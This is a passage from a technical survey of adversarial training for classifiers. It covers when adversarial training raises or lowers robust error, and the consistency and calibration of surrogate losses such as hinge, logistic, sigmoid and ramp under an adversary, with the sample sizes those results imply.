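Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that clean accuracy always rises with n/d in their plots, for both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ adversaries, though at different rates in the two regimes. Taheri and colleagues train on the hinge loss and find that clean and robust error both fall throughout. Double descent appears in neither paper, though it does occur in adversarially trained linear regression with the squared loss. These findings come from exact curves for particular settings, and no theorem establishes that the error must fall for every mean vector and budget.

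Taheri and colleagues draw the feature means from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/√d then exceeds the absolute value of the mean for about 38% of the features, and a budget of 0.9/√d does so for about 63%. With the linear loss, such a mix of features above and below the budget can make the clean loss rise over a range of sample sizes. With the hinge loss, the error rate shows no such rise for this mix. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also stress that accuracy can behave very differently under nonlinear losses than under the linear loss.

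In the ℓ∞ curves of Taheri and colleagues, the training budget barely affects clean accuracy when examples are very scarce. Adversarial training improves clean accuracy when there is somewhat more data and reduces it when there is a great deal. For robust accuracy, the best training budget is usually larger than the test budget, especially when n/d is small.

With unlimited data, adversarial training may have no advantage over ordinary training. Taheri and colleagues prove for ℓ₂ attacks that the robust error tends to the lowest achievable value for any training budget between 0 and ‖μ‖₂ = 1, including 0, which is ordinary training. When all features have the same noise, the direction μ gives both the lowest clean error and the lowest ℓ₂ robust error, so both methods converge to it.

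Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion for a different model. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution, and a hidden linear rule with some noise assigns the labels. If all features are of one type, the difference in both clean and robust error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks at least as fast as d/n.

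Adversarial training makes a lasting difference when the features differ. Tanner and colleagues split robust error into clean error and boundary error, the share of points that the classifier gets right but the adversary can flip. They consider two blocks of features, one easier to attack than the other, and let the learner choose how strongly to defend each. Shifting protection towards the vulnerable block raises clean error and lowers boundary error. Robust error, the sum of the two, falls if the adversary's budget at test time is small enough, but can rise otherwise. Protecting all features equally works well in their experiments because equal perturbations already do the most damage to the vulnerable features.

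The best training budget also depends on the direction of the attack. If the adversary mostly perturbs directions irrelevant to the label, a large enough budget eliminates the boundary error without a trade-off. If it perturbs the direction that determines the label, the learner has to find the best intermediate budget, for instance by cross-validation.

The robust error in this model includes some attacks that move an input across the hidden rule's boundary, so the rule would now label it differently. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives exact limits that count only perturbations that preserve the label.

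### When adversarial training raises robust error

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies an adversary who attacks only the informative part of the input. The first feature equals r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones. The other d − 1 features are standard normal and unrelated to the label. The adversary can move the first feature by up to ε, which is less than r/2, so a classifier that uses only the sign of this feature makes no robust errors.

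There are fewer training examples than noise features, so the noise features alone can separate the two classes in the training set. Let γ be the largest margin they can achieve by themselves. A classifier with weight w₁ on the signal and weights of total length v on the noise then has a worst-case training margin of up to

w₁(r/2 − ε_train) + vγ.

For weights of length 1, this is largest when w₁ and v are in the proportion r/2 − ε_train to γ. A larger training budget makes the signal less valuable to the learner and leaves the noise as valuable as before, so the learner shifts weight to the noise. The resulting error on perturbed test points is

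robust error = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/γ ),

which rises with the training budget for every test budget below r/2.

When r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and the test budget is 4.5, γ is about 4.4. Ordinary training then has a robust error of about 2%, while adversarial training with the same budget has a robust error of about 30%. Clarysse and colleagues extend the result to small ℓ₁ perturbations, where the worst attack also concentrates on a single feature. An ℓ₂ adversary has no such effect in the separable regime.

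More data solves this problem. As n grows, γ shrinks, and beyond about 2d examples the noise features alone can no longer separate the training set. The largest-margin classifier then uses only the signal, with or without adversarial training, and makes no robust errors. Min and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which adding data causes the harm.

Experiments on images show the same reversal. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR10 against an adversary who can black out any 2 × 2 square of pixels. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets and a lower one on large subsets. They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, with an adversary who brightens or darkens the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than 200 training images and lowered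 it when there were more. It made the networks slightly less likely to change their predictions under attack, but on small training sets the increase in clean error outweighed this.

Their results also contradict two common pieces of advice for small samples. Searching harder for the worst mask during training made the CIFAR10 networks less robust, and early stopping did not remove the harm. Taheri and colleagues recommend larger training budgets when data are scarce, but a budget of zero is best under the theorem of Clarysse and colleagues. The results differ because an ℓ∞ adversary perturbs all the features, while a directed one perturbs only the signal.

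### Neural networks at ordinary budgets

Adversarial training improves robust accuracy for standard small perturbations of images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network labelled every training image correctly, with and without perturbations, so it had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on those images. The paper attributes the lost clean accuracy to a shortage of data, and supports this with a convex problem in which one predictor is best for both clean and robust accuracy, but adversarial training needs more examples to find it.

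The gap between training and test accuracy on perturbed images has narrowed since 2018, when the CIFAR10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47% on the test set and about 50 points higher on the training set. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports robust accuracy of about 60% on the test set and 80% on the training set for methods from 2020 and 2021. These methods have higher robust test accuracy even though they fit the perturbed training set less closely.

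Larger models also tend to be more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits attack success rate against the number of parameters and finds a drop of about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase, from nearly 50% for small networks to under 15% for the largest. The attacks include random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are easier to withstand than the worst perturbation within a budget. The models also differ in size and training method, so the fit does not isolate the effect of the training set.

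A better-controlled test keeps the perturbation budget fixed and varies the number of training images. Schmidt and colleagues did this with images of house numbers, and robust accuracy kept improving as they added data. However, the theorems showing that more data can hurt concern unperturbed test points.

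## When minimising an adversarial surrogate also minimises robust error

A learner can minimise a surrogate such as the hinge or logistic loss on adversarially perturbed examples and still have robust error far above the lowest achievable value, even with unlimited data and a free choice of score function. No convex loss rules this out for every data distribution. The hinge and logistic losses do rule it out for many distributions, including the balanced Gaussian mixture when at least one mean exceeds the budget. The guarantees are weaker if the learner must choose a linear classifier.

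### Without an adversary, every input is a separate problem

Let η be the probability that an input x has the label +1, and let φ be the loss as a function of the signed score. A classifier that gives x the score α has an expected loss there of

ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

The surrogate risk is the average of this quantity over inputs. If the score can be any function of x, the learner can minimise the quantity at each input separately. Minimising the surrogate risk then gives the right labels as long as the best α is positive when η > ½ and negative when η < ½.

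A surrogate loss is consistent if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the clean error to its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition. The derivative of the expected loss at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative when φ′(0) < 0 and η > ½. Raising the score slightly above 0 then lowers the expected loss, and by convexity no score at or below 0 gives a loss as low.

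If a surrogate loss has a kink at 0, a classifier can come close to minimising it and still predict the less likely label. Suppose the slope is −2 just to the left of 0 and −1 just to the right. At an input with 60% positive labels, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0, and a score slightly below 0 predicts the negative label while barely increasing that loss.

When η = ½, a score of 0 is optimal for every convex loss, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). Without an adversary, this does not increase the classification error, since either label is wrong half the time.

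### What the adversary breaks

The worst-case loss at x depends on the scores of all inputs within the budget, so the best label for x depends on the labels nearby. Suppose that inputs occur equally often at two positions, and that the adversary can move either one to the other. The label is positive 90% of the time at the first position and 40% of the time at the second. Labelling the first position positive and the second negative gives the lowest clean error, 25%, but the adversary can then always cause a mistake, so the robust error is 100%. Labelling both positions positive gives the lowest possible robust error, 35%, even though the second position is more often negative.

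*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) uses a distribution on which minimising the adversarial version of any convex loss can fail to minimise robust error. In Frank's compact version, both classes are equally likely and uniform on a ball of radius ε. The classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n.

1. Every input in the ball is within ε of the centre. The adversary can move any positive example there, where the score is −1/n and the label is wrong.
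2. A negative example already has the score 1/n, so its label is wrong without any perturbation. The robust error is therefore 1 for every n.
3. The worst signed score is −1/n for both classes, so the adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0).
4. No classifier has a risk below φ(0). The adversarial risk is at least the clean risk, and since η = ½ everywhere, the clean risk of a convex loss is at least φ(0).

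The surrogate risk thus tends to its minimum while the robust error stays at 100%. A constant classifier has a robust error of 50%.

| n | Hinge | Logistic | Ramp, ρ = 1 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.313 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.744 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1 | 100% |
| Lowest possible | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 50% |

The ramp loss exposes the bad classifiers, because their ramp risk is twice the minimum.

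A small ball around the centre with the score −1/n works just as well as the single exceptional point, which may look contrived. The limit of these scores, f = 0, has the lowest robust error if a score of 0 always gets the same label, because the classifier is then constant. So a loss can have an exact minimiser with the lowest robust error and still be inconsistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) point out in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* that checking exact minimisers is enough to establish consistency without an adversary, but not with one.

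### Calibration and two corrections

Research on this question began with a weaker property called calibration. A surrogate is calibrated if, at any single input and for any label probability, getting the expected surrogate loss close to its minimum also gets the expected 0-1 loss close to its minimum. In the adversarial version, both losses are the worst case over all perturbations within the budget.

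Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear classifiers with weights of Euclidean length 1 and an ℓ₂ adversary. In this setting, a robust error occurs when the label (±1) times the score is at most ε. Where the labels are evenly split, a calibrated surrogate must assign a higher average loss to scores between −ε and ε than to scores of larger magnitude. But a convex loss averaged over the two labels is lowest at a score of 0, so no convex loss is calibrated.

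They also considered bounded, non-convex losses. Under some conditions on the shape, such a loss is calibrated if and only if

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α above ε and up to 1.

Minimising the adversarial sigmoid loss, with φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), need not minimise robust error, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is 1 for every α. Shifting the curve to the right by any positive amount fixes this. In one illustration with an attack budget of 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of points close enough to the boundary for an attack to change their predicted label, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss.

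The published paper also stated that calibration implies consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) disproved this with a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. Calibration is too weak to guarantee consistency because it lets the learner pick a different classifier for each input. In the two-position example, the average of the separate minima is 25%, but no single classifier has a robust error below 35%. The corrigendum also adds that, as an exception to the negative result, convex losses can be calibrated if η is at least some fixed distance from ½ at every input.

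Meunier and colleagues then allowed any score function. They proved that a calibrated loss cannot have 0 among the minimisers of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). This excludes every convex loss and the unshifted sigmoid. Since calibration is necessary for consistency, these losses are not adversarially consistent. They also proved that shifted versions of the sigmoid and similar curves are calibrated, but could not prove them consistent.

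They also object to the two earlier papers' convention of counting a score of 0 as an error for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary. If a single input has evenly split labels, a score of 0 minimises the surrogate but always counts as an error, although either label would be right half the time. The theorems below avoid this by assigning a fixed label to a score of 0.

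### A test that settles the matter for all functions

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the necessary condition is also sufficient. For a continuous, non-negative loss that never increases and tends to 0 for large scores, adversarial consistency holds for every distribution if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all α is below φ(0).

| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average | Consistent for every distribution? |
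|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted right by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ramp falling from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Ramp falling from 1 at z = 0 to 0 at z = ρ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Some papers reject "the ramp loss" and others recommend it because they use the name for two different losses. The margin bounds in the previous section use the ramp in the last row, which is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

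The proof compares the learner with a fixed optimal attack, which perturbs the two classes so that the lowest achievable surrogate risk is as high as possible.

1. If a sequence of score functions drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum, it must also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data.
2. In the limit, no other attack can raise the surrogate risk of these functions above what the fixed attack achieves.
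3. If the loss passes the test, the best score is at least some fixed distance from 0 whatever the value of η. Almost no attacked input can therefore keep a score close to 0.
4. Any other attack that changed a correct label to a wrong one would have to move the score across this gap, which would raise the surrogate loss by a definite amount. Step 2 rules this out except on a vanishing share of inputs, so the robust error also tends to its minimum.

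The hinge loss fails at step 3. Where the attacked labels are evenly split, scores of 1/n and −1/n give almost the same loss, so the adversary can exploit the change of sign without noticeably raising the surrogate risk.

The proof is shorter for the ramp loss. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and its lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest robust error, so the excess robust error is at most the excess adversarial ramp risk. However, no convex loss passes the test, and non-convex losses are harder to minimise.

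### When a convex loss is still consistent

The ball is an extreme case because the two classes are identical. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that if the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent for a given distribution exactly when that distribution's adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

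Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if the inputs they label differently can be relabelled in any pattern and the resulting classifier still has the lowest robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

An example by Frank shows such a harmless difference. Negative examples are spread evenly between −¼ and ¼ on a line and make up 10% of the data. Positive examples lie on either side, out to −1 and 1. With a budget of ⅛, labelling the whole line positive gives the lowest robust error, 10%. The robust error stays at 10% if the interval from −⅛ to ⅛ is labelled negative instead. The adversary can push any negative example out of that interval, so those examples remain robust errors. It cannot push a positive example into the interval (except at the very edge, which has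 probability zero), so no new errors appear. The same is true if only some scattered parts of the interval are labelled negative.

On the ball, predicting positive everywhere and predicting negative everywhere each have a robust error of 50%, but a classifier that predicts positive at some points and negative at others can have a robust error of 100%. A convex loss allows the learner to stay between the two separate solutions by giving scores close to 0.

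Consistency for robust error also does not determine clean error. Clean error is 5% with the full island and 10% without it, but robust error is 10% in both cases.

Frank also proves that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if, under some optimal attack, inputs with evenly split labels have total probability zero. The second condition is often easier to check.

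This settles the balanced Gaussian mixture in any number of dimensions. If the mean of at least one coordinate exceeds the ℓ∞ attack budget, the optimal attack leaves the two centres apart. The two labels are then equally likely only on the hyperplane halfway between the centres, which has probability zero, so the hinge and logistic losses are adversarially consistent. Otherwise, the attack makes the two classes identical and convex losses are not consistent, although always predicting the same class is then optimal.

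Other distributions behave differently, as Frank shows for one feature:

| Distribution | Budgets for which uniqueness holds |
|---|---|
| Equally likely Gaussians with means μ and −μ and equal variance | ε < μ |
| Equally likely Gaussians with the same mean and different variances | All |
| Inputs between −1 and 1, with one class's density rising in a straight line and the other's falling twice as steeply | All except about 0.22 |
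| Inputs uniform between −1 and 1, with 25% positive labels left of 0 and 75% right of it | None above 0 |

The last distribution is not especially strange, and the failure there can add 7.5 percentage points to the robust error. For a budget of 0.1, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 gives the lowest robust error, 32.5%, because moving the threshold to the right within this interval protects as many negative examples as it exposes positive ones. Suppose a learner gives inputs above 0.1 the score 1 and inputs below −0.1 the score −1, and divides the interval between them into narrow strips with alternating scores of 1/n and −1/n. As n grows and the strips narrow, the adversarial hinge risk tends to its minimum, but the robust error tends to 40%.

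The condition holds widely, but nobody has a general rule for when it does, and Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions satisfy it. Frank calls the known failure on the ball "fairly atypical" and notes that when one class is more common than the other, uniqueness often fails only at a few budgets. No general method exists for finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers in more than one dimension.

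If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent. In ℓ∞ experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the classes of common image datasets are well separated, at least in samples of a few thousand images. If this also holds for the full distributions, the choice of a convex loss cannot by itself explain poor robust accuracy on such images, and the causes lie in the sample size, the class of functions or the optimisation.

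### Moving the cut-off

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) argues that the negative results are not a reason to avoid convex losses. It shows that the problem disappears if the learner chooses the cut-off between positive and negative labels appropriately instead of fixing it at 0.

A short calculation shows why this works for the hinge loss. Limit the scores to the range from −1 to 1, which never raises the hinge loss. Let R(t) be the robust error of the classifier that labels x positive when f(x) > t. A positive example with lowest reachable score m is an error for every cut-off from m to 1, an interval of length 1 − m, and 1 − m is also its worst-case hinge loss. A negative example with highest reachable score M is an error for cut-offs from −1 to M, an interval of length 1 + M, which is again its worst-case hinge loss. Averaging over the data gives

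adversarial hinge risk = ∫ R(t) dt, for t from −1 to 1.

Half the hinge risk is therefore the average robust error over all cut-offs. If the hinge risk is within δ of its minimum, at least one cut-off has a robust error within δ/2 of the lowest possible. On the ball, only cut-offs between −1/n and 1/n are bad, including 0. The same is true of the strips. A learner could look for a better cut-off by estimating robust error on a small separate sample.

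### The linear loss

These theorems require a loss that tends to 0 for large scores, so they do not cover the linear loss −z, which falls without limit. If scores are unbounded, the linear loss is inconsistent even without an adversary, because raising the score at one input can outweigh an error at another, as in the three-point example of van Rooyen and colleagues.

If the scores must lie between −1 and 1, the linear loss plus 1 equals the hinge loss. Clipping any score function to this range changes no labels and never raises its hinge loss. The bounded linear loss is therefore adversarially consistent for the same distributions as the hinge loss. It is not consistent on the ball, but it is consistent on the balanced Gaussian mixture when some mean exceeds the perturbation budget.

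This does not make the linear-loss theorems of Chen and colleagues and Min and colleagues results about robust error, because those theorems bound the weights of a linear classifier, which does not bound its scores when the inputs are Gaussian. Under their box constraint, minimising the linear loss can fail to reach the lowest robust error even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example with seventeen features.

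### Linear classifiers and other restricted classes

All the positive results so far let the learner choose any function. With a restricted class, the learner can no longer adjust the score at one input without changing the scores at other inputs, so the argument for consistency fails even without an adversary. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) cites a 2012 result that the minimiser of a convex surrogate can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% when another classifier in the same class is almost perfect.

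Awasthi and colleagues prove that, with an adversary, no continuous margin loss is consistent for every distribution when the learner is restricted to linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1. Their result covers the ramp loss that passes Frank and Niles-Weed's test. The two theorems are compatible because Frank and Niles-Weed compare the learner with the best classifier of any kind, while Awasthi and colleagues compare it with the best linear classifier.

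The paper's main example places inputs uniformly on the unit circle, with an ℓ₂ budget of about 0.71. Labels are positive in the right half and negative in the lower left quarter. In the upper left quarter, three labels in four are negative. A linear classifier withstands attacks on a positive input only if the input lies within 45° of the weight vector, and on a negative input only if it lies within 45° of the opposite direction. The best weight vector points up and to the right at 45°, because the two 90° arcs where it can withstand attacks then avoid the upper left quarter, where the labels are mixed.

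| Training loss | Direction of the weights | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 0-1 loss | 45° | 50.0% |
| Hinge | 8.1° | 52.6% |
| Logistic | 8.1° | 52.6% |
| Ramp | 7.4° | 52.6% |

No score exceeds 1, so the hinge loss is the linear loss plus a constant, and its minimiser points in the direction of the average of yx, which is (7, 1). Subtracting the adversary's ε from every score does not change this direction. The average includes inputs that the adversary can flip in any case, and they pull the weights towards the best direction for clean accuracy, 0°. Here, the hinge classifier's robust error is less than three points higher than that of the most robust classifier, and its clean error is about 10%, compared with 25%.

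The second example shows that minimising a surrogate can fail to minimise robust error even when the class contains a perfect robust classifier. Positive inputs lie on a vertical segment with first coordinate 0.109 and second coordinate between 0 and about 0.99. Negative inputs are their mirror images through the origin. With a budget of 0.1, the weights (1, 0) make no robust errors, but every worst-case score is only 0.009. Putting weight on the second coordinate gives most inputs much higher scores, so minimising the hinge, logistic or sigmoid loss, or a wide ramp, gives a direction more than 75° away, with a robust error of 7% to 8%. The hinge loss fails because the weights are restricted to unit length. Weights of (112, 0) would raise every worst-case score above 1 and reduce the adversarial hinge loss to zero. A steeper ramp solves the problem without longer weights.

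Awasthi and colleagues prove that ramp losses are consistent within some classes, including networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted output weights. Their result requires that the lowest robust error in the class be zero, and that some function in the class have the lowest surrogate risk of all functions, including those outside the class. In the segment example, the steep ramp meets the second requirement but the wide one does not.

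Later work replaces the yes-or-no question with inequalities for a given class of classifiers, called H-consistency bounds. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves them for several families of surrogates, including smooth losses designed for adversarial training with more than two labels. The bounds limit how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the best in its class, in terms of its excess surrogate risk and a "minimizability gap". This gap is the difference between the lowest risk that a single classifier in the class can achieve and the average of the lowest risks the class can achieve at each input separately. It depends only on the loss, the class and the distribution, so more training cannot shrink it.

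## From surrogate risk to a number of samples

Consistency concerns the limit: as the excess adversarial surrogate risk falls to zero, so does the excess robust error. A sample size requires a rate. The usual argument first bounds the excess adversarial surrogate risk by some function r(n) of the number of training examples. It then finds a conversion function ζ, with ζ(0) = 0, such that every score function satisfies

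excess robust error ≤ ζ(excess adversarial surrogate risk).

The excess robust error after n examples is then at most ζ(r(n)).

### What the conversion costs

Suppose r(n) = √(d/n) with d = 100, and the goal is an excess robust error of at most 0.05. If ζ(z) = z, the surrogate risk also has to come within 0.05 of its minimum, which takes 100/0.05² = 40,000 examples. If ζ(z) = √z, it has to come within 0.0025, which takes 100/0.0025² = 16 million. A loss that is faster to estimate lowers both numbers:

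| Excess surrogate risk | Linear conversion, ζ(z) = z | Square-root conversion, ζ(z) = √z |
|---|---|---|
| √(d/n) | 40,000 | 16,000,000 |
| d/n | 2,000 | 40,000 |

Constant factors in ζ also affect the sample size. If ζ(z) = Kz and the surrogate risk shrinks like √(d/n), the required sample size grows by a factor of K², so K = 5 raises it from 40,000 examples to a million.

Most of the conversions below compare the learner with the best of all score functions, but a learner searches a limited family whose best member may have a higher surrogate risk. This difference does not shrink as n grows. If it is 0.02, the linear conversion leaves only 0.03 for estimation error, and the sample size rises from 40,000 to about 111,000. If it is 0.05 or more, the argument fails at every sample size. With the square-root conversion, the argument fails once the difference reaches 0.0025.

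### Losses that are quick to estimate convert slowly

Without an adversary, the conversion depends on how much predicting the less likely label raises the expected surrogate loss above its minimum. Let C(η) be the minimum expected loss at an input whose label is positive with probability η. With a convex loss φ, any score whose sign gives the less likely label has an expected loss of at least φ(0), so it exceeds the minimum by at least φ(0) − C(η).

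At an input with 55% positive labels, predicting the negative label raises the error by 0.1 and the hinge loss by at least 0.1, but it may raise the logistic loss by only 0.005. With 50.5% positive labels, the error rises by 0.01 and the hinge loss by at least 0.01, but the logistic loss may rise by only 0.00005. Bartlett and colleagues turned this comparison into a general bound. If the excess clean surrogate risk is z, the excess clean error is at most z for the hinge loss and √(2z) for the logistic loss.

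*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) showed that the contrast is general. Every consistent surrogate that is convex and piecewise linear has a linear conversion. If a surrogate is locally strongly convex with a locally Lipschitz gradient (roughly, it curves everywhere and has no kinks), ζ(z) is at least a constant times √z for small z. Smooth losses typically have a faster estimation rate, 1/n instead of 1/√n, so after conversion both kinds of loss have a rate of 1/√n, as in the two entries of 40,000 in the table.

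Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, had already found this trade-off for smoothed versions of the hinge loss. More smoothing speeds up estimation but weakens the conversion from surrogate risk to 0-1 risk. They also found that a well-chosen smooth loss can give a rate faster than 1/√n under favourable conditions.

Assumptions about the data can remove the square root. Under bounded noise (Massart's condition), η is at least some distance α from ½ at almost every input. Predicting the wrong label at such an input puts the expected surrogate loss at least φ(0) − C(½ − α) above its minimum, so the conversion is linear for smooth losses too. For the logistic loss with α = 0.05, however, the constant is about 200.

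### The optimal attack

Frank's paper on adversarial surrogate risk bounds extends these conversions to adversarial training. The learner can't treat inputs separately when there is an adversary, and Frank solves this problem by using the optimal attack from the consistency proof in the previous section.

This attack shifts every example by at most ε, before the learner chooses a score function, to make the learner's lowest achievable surrogate risk as high as possible. By a minimax theorem, this risk is the same as when the adversary attacks after the learner chooses. An attack that is optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the 0-1 loss. Once the attack is fixed, the learner has an ordinary classification problem, with a new label probability η* at each attacked input. For the balanced Gaussian mixture with one feature and ε below the mean, an optimal attack moves each class towards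 the other by ε.

Frank's main linear bound assumes that the loss is continuous, never increases and tends to 0 for large scores. If some optimal attack leaves η* at least α from ½ almost everywhere, and C(½ − α) < φ(0), then

excess robust error ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · (excess adversarial surrogate risk) / (φ(0) − C(½ − α)).

When α = 0, the data need not meet any condition, but the loss must satisfy C(½) < φ(0), which is the test for adversarial consistency. Convex losses fail this test, so they need α > 0.

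When the lowest robust error is zero, a simpler bound holds with the constant 1/φ(0). The constant is 1/φ(0) because a robust error means that the adversary can bring the margin (the label times the score) to 0 or below, where the loss is at least φ(0).

The table lists the constants and, in brackets, the number of examples needed to reach an excess robust error of 0.05 if every loss has an excess surrogate risk of √(100/n).

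| Loss | Any distribution | Optimal attack leaves every label at least 75% certain | Lowest robust error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1 (40,000) | 1 (40,000) | 1 (40,000) |
| Sigmoid shifted right by 1 | 11.3 (5.1 million) | 5.4 (1.2 million) | 1.4 (75,000) |
| Hinge | None | 5.2 (1.1 million) | 1 (40,000) |
| Logistic | None | 20.0 (16 million) | 1.4 (83,000) |

For the ramp loss, the general formula gives 5.2, but a separate argument in Frank's earlier work gives 1. Frank notes that the factor (3 + √5)/2 may be larger than necessary.

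The factor comes from splitting the positive examples into three cases, using a small positive score β. The negative examples work the same way.

1. No attack does more damage than the optimal one: either it already causes an error or no attack can. The conversion without an adversary, applied to the attacked data, covers this case.
2. Another attack causes an error, although the score after the optimal attack is at least β. That other attack raises the loss from at most φ(β) to at least φ(0), which adds to the adversarial surrogate risk.
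3. Another attack causes an error, and the score after the optimal attack is between 0 and β. Such a small score has an expected loss of at least φ(β) on the attacked data, where a better score would achieve C(½ − α) or less.

A larger β strengthens the second case and weakens the third. Balancing the two gives (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62.

The noise condition must hold for the attacked data, and bounded noise in the original data does not guarantee this. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two intervals separated by a gap of 2δ, and labels are positive 25% of the time on the left and 75% on the right. For ε ≤ δ, leaving the data alone is an optimal attack, so the bound holds with α = ¼. If the gap closes, the original labels are just as uneven, but every optimal attack with ε > 0 creates evenly split inputs with positive probability, and convex losses are no longer consistent. Frank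 leaves open which assumptions on the original data guarantee the condition after an attack, except in the case of zero robust error.

### Convex losses on overlapping classes

In the Gaussian mixture, η* passes smoothly through ½ at the boundary, so no α above 0 works. For this case, Frank proves a bound that depends on the distribution and covers any convex loss that is adversarially consistent for that distribution.

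Let H(s) be the probability, under an optimal attack, that η* is within s of ½. (If this function is not concave, the smallest concave function above it takes its place.) For an excess adversarial surrogate risk of z, the bound is

excess robust error ≤ 6 · ( s + √( −2e · H(s) · ln(2H(s)) ) ),

with the square root capped at 1. For the hinge loss s = z/6, and for the logistic loss s is about √(z/3). The more attacked inputs have nearly even labels, the larger H(s) and the weaker the bound.

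For the Gaussian mixture, H(s) is proportional to s when s is small. The bound for the hinge loss is then of order √(z ln(1/z)), whereas without an adversary it is linear in z. The bound for the logistic loss is of order z^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor.

With one feature, means ±0.7, σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the bound guarantees an excess robust error of at most 0.05 only if the excess hinge risk is at most about two millionths. If the excess hinge risk shrinks as √(100/n), reaching that level takes about 23 trillion examples. The bound therefore proves that a rate exists but isn't useful for deciding how much data to collect.

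The proof may account for much of that number, but not for the square root. Suppose a score function is 1 above 0.138 and −1 below −0.138, and in between it alternates between tiny positive and tiny negative scores in very narrow strips. Its adversarial hinge risk is only 0.0033 above the minimum, but its robust error is 35.9%, five points above the minimum, because the adversary can push any example in the middle region into a strip with the wrong sign. Making the middle region half as wide roughly halves the excess error and quarters the excess hinge risk, which is a square-root relationship. A guarantee based on any conversion that covers this function therefore needs at least 9 million examples at the rate of √(100/n), compared with 40,000 for a linear conversion with constant 1.

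Without an adversary, the strips do little harm, since roughly half of the middle region has the right label anyway and the labels there are nearly even. Moving the cut-off to slightly above the tiny positive scores also helps, because the classifier then becomes a single threshold at 0.138 and its excess robust error falls from 5 points to 0.17. This agrees with the rule in the previous section that the best cut-off's excess robust error is at most half the excess hinge risk.

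Frank leaves open whether the bounds are the best possible. The strips show that a square root is unavoidable for the hinge loss on this mixture, but they don't show whether the logarithm or the constants can be improved. Frank also says that no one has studied how the adversarial conversions interact with the number of samples needed to estimate the surrogate risk. Mahdavi and colleagues addressed this question for the setting without an adversary.

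### Linear classifiers on Gaussian data

The conversion can be much better for linear classifiers, because a linear score cannot alternate in strips. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for the Gaussian mixture and linear classifiers without a bias term, every strictly decreasing surrogate has the same best direction as the robust 0-1 loss.

Take σ = 1 and weights of Euclidean length 1. Let t be the average worst-case signed score, ⟨w,μ⟩ minus ε times the dual norm of w, and let g be a standard normal variable. Then

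adversarial surrogate risk = E[φ(t + g)],

robust error = Φ(−t).

Both fall as t rises, so the direction with the largest t minimises both. This also holds for any other length, and against an ℓ∞ adversary this direction is the soft-thresholded mean. The hinge loss is flat for scores above 1, but its average over g still falls strictly as t rises, so the same direction minimises that average. The argument does not extend to the box constraint, which allows different lengths in different directions.

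These formulas also give a conversion rate, which Dobriban and colleagues do not derive. A small shortfall in t raises the robust error and the surrogate risk in fixed proportion. If the best t is 1, the excess robust error near the optimum is about 0.5 times the excess hinge risk and about 0.8 times the excess logistic risk. The logistic loss therefore converts linearly here, although it is smooth. This does not contradict Frongillo and Waggoner's lower bound, which applies to conversions that must work for every distribution and score function.

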